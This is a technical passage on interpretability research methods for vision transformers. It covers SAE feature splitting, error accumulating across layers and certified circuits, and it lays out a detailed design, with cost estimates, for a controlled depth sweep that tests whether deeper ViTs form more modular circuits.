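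Feature splitting and absorption could both make circuits for different classes look more separate than they are. Suppose a small dictionary trained on a ViT has one feature for floppy ears, which appears in the circuits for beagles and basset hounds. A larger dictionary trained on the same ViT might split it into "beagle ears" and "basset ears", so the two circuits would no longer share a feature for floppy ears. With absorption, the floppy-ear feature might remain but stay inactive on beagles because a beagle feature already includes floppy ears. It would then be missing from the beagle circuit.

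Splitting can also make a circuit smaller or larger. The circuit for a single beagle might need only one specific feature instead of several general ones, but a circuit for all dogs would need a separate feature for each breed.

Researchers often make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the network's width. This gives ViT-Large a bigger dictionary than ViT-Base at every layer, which could lead to more feature splitting. Adding layers without changing the width requires more dictionaries but not larger ones, and the same general feature may split in some layers and not in others.

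Absorption is unlikely to be the main reason SAEs differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption becomes more common with fewer active features and longer training, whereas seed differences shrink under both conditions. They found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, but note that the available test may not suit SAEs trained on MLPs.

A researcher can check for splitting by repeating the analysis with several dictionary sizes at each depth. If circuits overlap less in the deeper network only when the dictionary is large, splitting is a likely explanation. Ablating the "beagle ears" feature and measuring the basset score would give more direct evidence, because features with separate labels can still affect the same classes.

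### Features from untrained networks

SAEs can find features that seem meaningful even in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic explanations of SAE features can look plausible for transformers with random weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE settings. SAEs trained on this network could also get high scores for automatic explanations, but far fewer of their features were stable. Stability distinguished the trained network from the random one over a wide range of similarity thresholds.

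Interpretability scores alone can therefore exaggerate how much structure a network has learned. When comparing depths, the useful control is to run the whole analysis, from training the SAE to grouping components, on an untrained ViT of each depth. If the untrained networks also have better separated groups at 24 blocks than at 12, the architecture or the measurement is enough to produce the trend.

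### Errors that accumulate across layers

To trace a decision through the network, researchers often link SAE features from one layer to the next. Every SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, so a longer chain has more places to lose information.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, David reports trying to explain GPT-2 small's predictions this way, using a replication of the gradient-based method by Marks and colleagues. For each prompt, the method selected the most influential features in each sublayer and estimated how strongly they affected one another.

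David found that the most important feature just before the output matched the model's top prediction for only two of five prompts. For "Copyright (C", the feature promoted closing brackets, and for "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the model's top prediction was "hello", but the feature promoted computer code.

Even for the two successful prompts, the earlier features didn't explain the prediction. David couldn't interpret two of the three strongest inputs to the closing-bracket feature, and the third promoted casual exclamations. At least two of the three were also among the strongest inputs to the "question" feature. David concludes that SAEs trained on separate layers can't be linked into complete explanations, and that methods such as cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary.

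Five prompts are too few to establish this as a general rule, and looking only at the top feature may miss a prediction that many features support together. David also didn't measure whether the errors grew from layer to layer, so the post doesn't show that the chain's length caused it to fail.

Longer chains are still likely to be less reliable. Suppose a researcher replaces the activations after every block with SAE reconstructions, and each replacement preserves 98% of the class score. If these fractions multiply, 78% of the score remains after 12 blocks and 62% after 24. The actual loss could be smaller because neighbouring SAEs may miss the same information, or larger because each SAE after the first receives activations changed by earlier errors.

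Indirect effects also make direct effects harder to measure. In David's example, features A, B, C and D are in successive sublayers. A affects D directly, but also through B, through C, and through B and C together. To find the direct effect, the method has to subtract the effects of these three indirect routes. If every sublayer can send signals to every later one, two features n steps apart have 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 indirect routes between them, which is 3 routes for 3 steps and 2,047 for 12. Linking only nearby sublayers avoids most of these subtractions but makes the chain of links between distant features longer.

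Accumulated error would usually make circuits in deeper networks look less sparse than they are, because a circuit might need extra features to reach the same faithfulness even if the underlying computation is no larger. But when researchers include each SAE's error as a single node, as Marks and colleagues do, a circuit may look smaller than it is because its error nodes carry much of the computation.

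Researchers can measure how reconstruction error accumulates by inserting reconstructions in one block, then two, and so on, and recording the accuracy each time. They should also report how much faithfulness a circuit loses without its error nodes. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs provide a further check because they don't require reconstructions.

### Circuits that change with the images

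Circuits can also change when a researcher uses different examples of the same class, as the repeated Vi-CD runs showed. Anani and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, where rewording the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found.

If circuits are less reproducible in a deeper network, the overlap between classes will fall even if the classes are no better separated. Suppose two circuits for the same class have an average overlap of 0.70 in a 12-block network, and circuits for different classes have an average overlap of 0.35. In a 24-block network, these overlaps might be 0.50 and 0.25. The overlap between classes has fallen by 0.10, but in both networks it is half the overlap within a class. Reporting both overlaps lets readers distinguish lower reproducibility from better separation.

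Anani and colleagues developed certified circuits to exclude components that depend on a few particular examples. Their method can use any circuit search, which it runs on many random subsets of the images. Each run omits each image with probability p_del. The method keeps a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs and rejects one that is absent from more than that share. It abstains on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

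After allowing for sampling error, the decisions to keep or reject components come with a guarantee. They would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r images, where:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues mainly used τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images per class. For language tasks, they set p_del to 0.99 and achieved guarantees for up to 59 changes, but with 100 prompts per task, this leaves an average of only one prompt per run.

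The largest improvements in vision came from ResNet-101, a convolutional network. Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits peaked at 83% with 70%. In ViT-B/16, the peak accuracies of the two methods differed by at most about two percentage points. The ViT experiment included only the output channels of the MLPs, so it provides no evidence about attention heads.

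High accuracy doesn't show that these circuits are faithful. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 classified only 7% of images correctly, while its certified circuits reached 94%. A faithful circuit would make most of the full network's mistakes. Each test also used only images of the circuit's own class, as in the Vi-CD experiments.

The certified circuits were very consistent between runs. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.973. This figure isn't directly comparable with the lower overlap between Vi-CD runs, because each Vi-CD run used a new set of images.

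Certification could exaggerate sparsity in deeper networks if their blocks repeat the same work. If a search such as Vi-CD keeps one of two interchangeable heads in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither reaches the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit omits both even though the network needs one of them. If a 24-block ViT has more of these pairs than a 12-block one, its certified circuits may be smaller for this reason alone.

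The number of images also affects abstention. When Anani and colleagues asked for guarantees against more changes, the method abstained on 50% to 75% of components in ResNet-101 with 50 images per class. With 500 images, it abstained on less than 30%, even with a guarantee against 11 changes. A comparison of depths should therefore use the same number of images at every depth and report the abstention rate with circuit size. Ablating the excluded components together would show whether the network still depends on them.

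## Design of a controlled depth sweep

A depth sweep trains networks with different numbers of layers while holding other factors fixed. A short search found no published experiment that trains ViTs at several depths and measures circuit size or causal clustering. Researchers have run a closer test on language models, and earlier studies show how to separate the effects of depth from those of width.

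### The closest published experiments

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song et al., 2026) trains language models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers at the same width, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. It then replaces each layer with the linear map that best approximates it, and counts the layer as effective if this raises the loss by more than 10%.

By that test, all 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model, 13 of 16 and 15 of 24 in the next two, and 18 of 32 in the deepest. Going from 12 to 32 layers added six effective ones. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares of effective layers, falling from 0.75 to 0.53.) These counts suggest that many added layers do little, but they don't show how computation is distributed among the effective ones.

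Muhtar and colleagues also calculated a causal score, which measures how much skipping one layer changes what the later layers do. The score declined with depth, but its formula divides the average effect by the square root of the number of layers. The score would therefore fall by 39% from 12 to 32 layers even if the average effect stayed the same (√(12/32) ≈ 0.61). A sweep of ViTs should report the average effect before any division by depth.

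*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes transformers of several depths trained on the same synthetic data. In all the models with enough layers for the task, the similarity between layers followed the same trend, stretched to fit the model's depth. This fits the idea that added layers repeat existing computation, though different circuits can produce similar representations.

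*Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) built modular structure into MLPs and found that its benefit reversed in networks with eight layers. The experiment tested whether modules help a network learn, but the claim about depth is that training produces them.

### Lessons from studies of depth and width

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) varied depth and width separately in ResNets, which are convolutional networks with a residual stream. The deeper networks developed "block structure", a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. Dropping residual blocks from this run hardly affected accuracy.

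Nguyen and colleagues found block structure in wide networks as well as deep ones, and in smaller networks when they reduced the training data. A network's capacity relative to its data seems to cause this redundancy, but a study that varied only depth might have attributed it to depth. A depth sweep therefore needs a comparison with wider networks and another with less training data.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared 100 deep and 100 wide networks whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable, and found that the two groups made different mistakes. On ImageNet, deep and wide networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes, though the differences were small. Wide networks were 0.3 points better on buildings and landscapes, deep networks were 0.3 points better on consumer goods, and both reached 81.6% on dogs. Since two networks with equal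 overall accuracy can differ on the classes whose circuits a researcher extracts, accuracy on those classes needs checking separately.

*Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of ViT shape. It started from a large model with 40 layers, a width of 1,968 and 6,144 MLP neurons per layer, then reduced one of these at a time, keeping the other two large so that they were unlikely to limit the result. As computation grows, the best number of MLP neurons grows fastest (with an exponent of 0.6), followed by depth (0.45) and width (0.22). When all three grow together, ten times the computation calls for about 1.6 times as many neurons per layer, 1.4 times as many layers and 1.2 times the width.

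One model with this kind of shape, 18 layers deep and 880 wide, reached 78.5% on an ImageNet test, compared with 76.6% for a ViT-B/14 trained with the same amount of computation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that small departures from the best shape lowered accuracy noticeably, though they didn't study circuits. Some networks in a depth sweep will have poor shapes, and their circuits might differ simply because they classify images less well.

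### The networks to train

ViT-Small is a convenient starting point, with 12 blocks, a width of 384 and six heads per block. Each block has about 12 × 384² = 1.77 million weights, so the 12 blocks have 21.2 million.

The main arm keeps the width at 384 and uses 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 blocks. The number of weights then grows with depth, from 5.3 million to 84.9 million. A second arm uses the same depths but keeps the number of weights constant by changing the width:

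width = 384 × √(12 / number of blocks)

For 24 blocks, this gives a width of 271.5, which isn't a whole number of 64-dimensional heads. Rounding down to four heads (256 dimensions) would give the network 11% too few weights, and rounding up to five would give it 39% too many. Using four heads of 68 dimensions gives a width of 272 and brings the number of weights within 0.5% of the target. The six-block network has the same problem, which eight 68-dimensional heads solve.

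A third arm keeps the depth at 12 and uses the same five widths. Each network in the main arm then has a partner that reaches the same number of weights through width:

| Blocks | Weights at width 384 | Width for 21.2 million weights | Partner with 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 million | 768 (12 heads of 64) | Width 192 |
| 6 | 10.6 million | 544 (8 heads of 68) | Width 272 |
| 12 | 21.2 million | 384 (6 heads of 64) | Same network |
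| 24 | 42.5 million | 272 (4 heads of 68) | Width 544 |
| 48 | 84.9 million | 192 (3 heads of 64) | Width 768 |

These figures leave out the embeddings and the classifier, which add between 0.4 and 1.5 million weights depending on the width.

In the equal-parameter arm, the 48-block network's residual stream has only 192 dimensions, a quarter as many as the 3-block network's. Worse separation at 48 blocks could therefore come from crowding in the stream rather than from depth itself.

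Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by keeping the width and the attention layers the same and changing only the number of MLP neurons. For a ViT of width 384, the number of neurons per block, m, has to satisfy:

blocks × (4 × 384² + 2 × 384 × m) = 21.2 million

Each MLP would have 8,448 neurons in the network with 3 blocks, 3,840 with 6, 1,536 with 12 and 384 with 24. A network with 48 blocks would exceed the parameter budget, because its attention layers alone would have 28.3 million weights. Petty and colleagues found that performance began to decline once an MLP had fewer neurons than the model's width, so the network with 24 blocks is at the limit. Including these networks would show whether the result at equal parameters depends on the width of the stream.

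The last arm shares weights. It runs the 12 blocks of ViT-Small two or four times, which gives 24 or 48 steps with 21.2 million weights.

### The training recipe

All networks should train on the same 1,281,167 ImageNet images for the same number of steps, with the same batch size, augmentation and patch size, and therefore the same 197 tokens. Training from scratch on ImageNet is still common. *ViT-5* (2026), for example, does this with a slightly modified DeiT-III recipe.

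A simpler training recipe would leave fewer settings that might interact with depth. Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) found in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* that plain ViTs can do well on ImageNet with standard augmentation and no sophisticated regularisation. Stochastic depth should be off in every network, since it makes neighbouring layers more alike.

The training recipe can reverse the apparent effect of size. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists the accuracy of the standard models after 300 epochs (passes through the data) under several recipes. ViT-L reached 74.0% with the recipe by Steiner and colleagues, two points below ViT-S, but 83.0% with the paper's own recipe, about three points above ViT-S.

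The best learning rate can also change with depth. A researcher can tune it separately for each network, as Muhtar and colleagues did, or scale down each block's output so that one learning rate works at every depth. In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), Bordelon, Noci and colleagues divided each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks. The best learning rate then stayed about the same across depths, including in ViTs, although they trained ViTs on ImageNet for only 10 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary ViTs also kept roughly the same best learning rate but gained less from extra depth.

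Later work favours dividing by the number of blocks itself. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that this works from 3 to 192 layers. According to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), this scaling keeps the best learning rate stable in GPT-2-style models, whereas an alternative called Depth-μP doesn't.

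These choices could affect circuits as well as accuracy. *Don't be lazy* (2025) argues that some scaling rules leave a network's layers in the lazy regime, where they barely learn new features. Such a rule might leave a deep network with few specialised heads, even if depth would otherwise have produced them.

The main runs should use ordinary blocks with a separately tuned learning rate, because most ViTs in earlier circuit studies have ordinary blocks. Repeating the 12- and 24-block networks with scaled outputs would show whether the result depends on the recipe.

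Tuning the learning rate also changes the strength of weight decay. In its usual form, weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by the learning rate times the decay coefficient, so a network with half the learning rate needs twice the coefficient for the same shrinkage. This shrinkage is worth controlling because Muhtar and colleagues found that stronger weight decay was associated with more effective layers.

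### Equal training and equal accuracy

The networks will differ in accuracy even after the same training. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* reports accuracies of 72.7% for ViT-Ti, 79.7% for ViT-S and 82.2% for ViT-B with one recipe. If a 24-block network has smaller circuits than a 6-block one, the reason may be its higher accuracy rather than its depth.

Petty and colleagues faced the same problem with language models, because their deeper models also predicted text better. They took each deeper model from the point in training where it predicted text only as well as a fully trained shallower one, then finetuned both. The deeper models still did better on tasks that combine familiar words in new ways, so their advantage didn't come only from better language modelling.

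Researchers could save checkpoints of each ViT regularly and compare the deeper networks at the point where they first match the final accuracy of the 6-block network. But the deeper networks would have had less training and might still be at a high learning rate. An early checkpoint can also lack a structure that the finished network would have. The outlier tokens in DINOv2, for example, appeared only after a third of training. Shorter runs that complete their learning-rate schedule would avoid the high learning rate, but the deeper networks would still have had less training.

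The sweep needs to compare networks both after equal training and at equal accuracy. If an effect appears after equal training but disappears at equal accuracy, it probably comes from differences in accuracy. If it appears only at equal accuracy, it might come from stopping the deeper networks early.

Both conditions are easier to meet when the networks have the same shape. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares transformers that have the same width, data, training schedule and final quality and differ only in their activation function. The circuits had 26 to 36 components with the alternative functions and 53 with the original one, and the difference held for every seed.

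### How many seeds

Five training runs per architecture, each with a different seed, would be a reasonable minimum. The sample size is the number of trained networks, so measuring 100 classes in one network doesn't replace training another.

Suppose the number of heads in an average circuit varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s. With five networks at each of two depths, the standard error of the difference between the two means is s × √(2/5) = 0.63s. The true difference would have to be about 2s for an 80% chance of detecting it.

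Using all five depths is more efficient. If circuit size changes by the same amount with each doubling of depth, the standard error of that change is s/√50 = 0.14s for 25 networks, so the sweep could detect a change of about 0.4s per doubling.

That calculation assumes a gradual trend. To find a threshold, researchers would need to add depths where the first results change most, such as 8 and 10 blocks if the largest change is between 6 and 12. The threshold could also be lower. In experiments by Petty and colleagues, performance on three tasks levelled off between two and six layers, and this depth hardly changed with model size. If the largest change in ViTs is between 3 and 6 blocks, the sweep should also include networks with 1, 2 and 4 blocks.

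### Extracting comparable circuits

Researchers should choose the classes and images before training. They could set aside 300 training images from each of 100 classes, or 2.3% of the dataset. To find circuits, they would use 128 of these images per class that all the compared networks classify correctly. They would test the circuits on the remaining images. Dog breeds would be useful classes because deep and wide ResNets were equally accurate on them.

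The sweep should use the same search method, corrupted images and image order for every network. The pruning threshold has to be set separately for each network so that all the circuits reach the same faithfulness, such as 0.8 or 0.9. The sweep can then compare how many heads and edges each circuit contains, and what share of the network they represent. Zhang's evaluation suite, IMPACT, controls for differences in circuit extraction and could be a useful starting point.

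A single number summarizing the whole curve would also help. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and caps faithfulness at 1 so that exceeding the full model's score doesn't add to the area. For a depth sweep, the horizontal axis should show the number of components rather than the fraction. A circuit of constant size is a smaller fraction of a larger network, so with fractions the area would increase as the network grew, even if the circuit stayed the same size.

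Researchers could train TopK SAEs one third of the way through each network, two thirds of the way through, and at the end, because these positions fall on whole blocks at all five depths. In the 48-block network, they are blocks 16, 32 and 48. Using k = 16, 32 and 64 at each position, with three seeds per setting, would give 27 SAEs per network.

*A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* describes SAEs with 16 features per input dimension, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens. At that ratio, a ViT of width 384 would need 6,144 features. Training on 1.2 billion tokens would take nearly five passes through ImageNet. In the arms that vary width, researchers should repeat the analysis with 6,144 features at every width to rule out an effect of dictionary size.

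### Untrained, shuffled and frozen baselines

The full analysis should also be run on untrained networks of every shape. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* recommends such baselines as a routine check. Learning can explain only the part of a rise in separation that exceeds the rise in untrained networks.

The SAEs need their own baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs partly frozen at random values. With three seeds each, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. But they were significantly better in only 20 of the 30 at editing the model's behaviour, and in only 21 on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept. A lower reconstruction error at one depth therefore doesn't guarantee more useful features.

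To test for causal clusters, researchers would compare Newman's Q with its value after shuffling the table of effects. Q usually varies less between shuffles in larger graphs, and the 48-block network has 288 heads while the 3-block one has 18, so the same small excess over chance could look highly significant at 48 blocks and insignificant at 3. The size of the excess is more comparable across depths than its significance, especially if researchers also calculate it for random samples of 18 heads from each network.

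### Testing the groups on held-out images

The most important measurement is how well the proposed groups, such as dog heads and vehicle heads, pass the group ablation test. On images that played no part in the clustering, a researcher would ablate the dog heads, starting with the most important, until the dog logits had lost half the difference between the full and the empty network. The damage to the vehicle logits, measured the same way, gives a separation score:

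separation = 1 − (damage to the other classes / damage to the target classes)

If the vehicle logits have lost 10% by the time ablating the dog heads has cut the dog logits by 50%, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. The reverse test ablates the vehicle heads and measures the drop in the dog logits. Both tests fix the damage to the target logits rather than the number of heads ablated, because a deeper network may have several heads that can replace one another.

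For a stricter test, researchers could form the groups from half of the classes and test them on the other half. A true group of dog-related attention heads should also matter for breeds that weren't in the table of effects. Random groups of heads from the same blocks would provide a baseline.

Testing both ways matters because one group may be necessary for everything. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call the full pattern a double dissociation, a term from neuroscience. They also point out that a network's modules may not correspond to individual neurons. When "dog" and "car" lie along the diagonals between two neurons, as in the earlier example, a researcher can still remove either direction alone.

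They demonstrated this with two kinds of recurrent network, one using the softplus activation function and the other tanh. Both learned 11 cognitive tasks. The scores below measure double dissociation for two of the tasks, where a higher score means better separation:

| Parts removed | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

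Only one of the two kinds of network is modular when modularity is measured on single neurons. When it is measured on subspaces, both are modular to some extent and the difference between them is much smaller. Depth could similarly change how well modules in ViTs align with heads and neurons without changing how separable the modules are.

A depth sweep should therefore include subspaces. At each of the three positions, a researcher would look for a rotation that separates two groups of classes, then set one subspace to zero on held-out images. Saha and colleagues tested their vision models by retrieving similar images rather than by ablation, so this experiment would be new. Held-out images and a control with shuffled class labels are essential because a rotation of 384 dimensions has 73,536 free parameters and can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

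### What it would cost

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a transformer is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses it for a model with 415.7 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, giving about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

For ViT-Small, 300 epochs of ImageNet contain 1,281,167 × 300 × 197 = 7.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens, so the estimate is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add 4% to 17% depending on the width. For the weight-shared networks, N has to count a block each time it runs.

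| Arm | New networks | Operations per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Five depths at width 384 | 5 | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Equal parameters, different widths | 4 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Equal parameters, different MLP sizes | 3 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five widths at 12 blocks | 4 | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Shared weights | 2 | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 18 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |

Five seeds would require 90 training runs and 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. The total would rise to about 1.7 × 10²¹ with short runs to tune the learning rate and, for 12 and 24 blocks only, additional runs with a second training recipe and with a half-sized dataset.

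Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained their largest shape-optimised model in 230,000 TPUv3 core-hours. They report 9 × 10²¹ operations, but that number matches the forward passes alone (221 billion operations for each of 40 billion images), and training takes about three times as many. At the same speed, the whole sweep would take about 14,000 core-hours, or 6% of the time for that one model. Small networks use hardware less efficiently, so the true figure could be several times higher.

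If we assume a processor sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the sweep would take about 4,700 hours on one processor. Eight processors would take about a month, or several months at the lower speeds that are more realistic for small networks.

A small laboratory could start with six networks: 6, 12 and 24 blocks at width 384, 12 blocks at widths 272 and 544, and 12 shared blocks run twice. Training them for 90 epochs with three seeds each would take around 190 hours at the same assumed speed, or about four days on eight processors each running at a quarter of that speed. This smaller experiment could detect only large effects, of about 1.3s per doubling of depth.

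Circuit extraction takes far more compute in deep networks than in shallow ones. With six heads per block, the graph has 1,105 possible edges at 12 blocks and 16,513 at 48. Each test also takes four times as long at 48 blocks, so an exact edge search needs about 60 times as much compute. Running one search for each of 100 classes would take about 1% of the compute used to train the 12-block network and 18% of that used to train the 48-block one. Repeating the search 20 times per class, as Żukowska and colleagues did, would take more compute than training the 48-block network, so repeated searches should cover only a few classes.

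### What each explanation predicts

The arms are useful because the explanations disagree about them. In the table, "separation" means the score on held-out images.

| Explanation | 12 to 48 blocks at width 384 | 12 to 48 blocks at equal parameters | Width 192 to 768 at 12 blocks | 12 shared blocks run four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth creates new modules | More groups, better separation | Same, but weaker if the narrow stream is crowded | Little change | Little change if modules need new weights |
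| Added layers repeat computation | Same groups with more heads; separation unchanged | Same groups; separation unchanged | No clear prediction | Much like the ordinary 48-block network |
| Width separates features | No improvement, perhaps worse | Worse separation | Better separation | No improvement |
| The training recipe causes the difference | Changes with the recipe | Changes with the recipe | Changes with the recipe | Changes with the recipe |
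| The measurement causes the difference | Smaller share of edges, same number; separation unchanged | Same pattern | Depends on graph and dictionary size | Same pattern if every use of a head counts |

The number of heads in a circuit can rise under either of the first two explanations, so the separation score has to distinguish them. The weight-shared network then shows whether any improvement needs new weights or only more steps.

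More than one explanation can be right. Depth might create new modules up to 12 blocks and repeat them after that, in which case separation would rise from 3 to 12 blocks and then level off. Greater width might further improve separation at any depth. A single straight line fitted to all five depths could hide the leveling off, so researchers should also report the change at each doubling.
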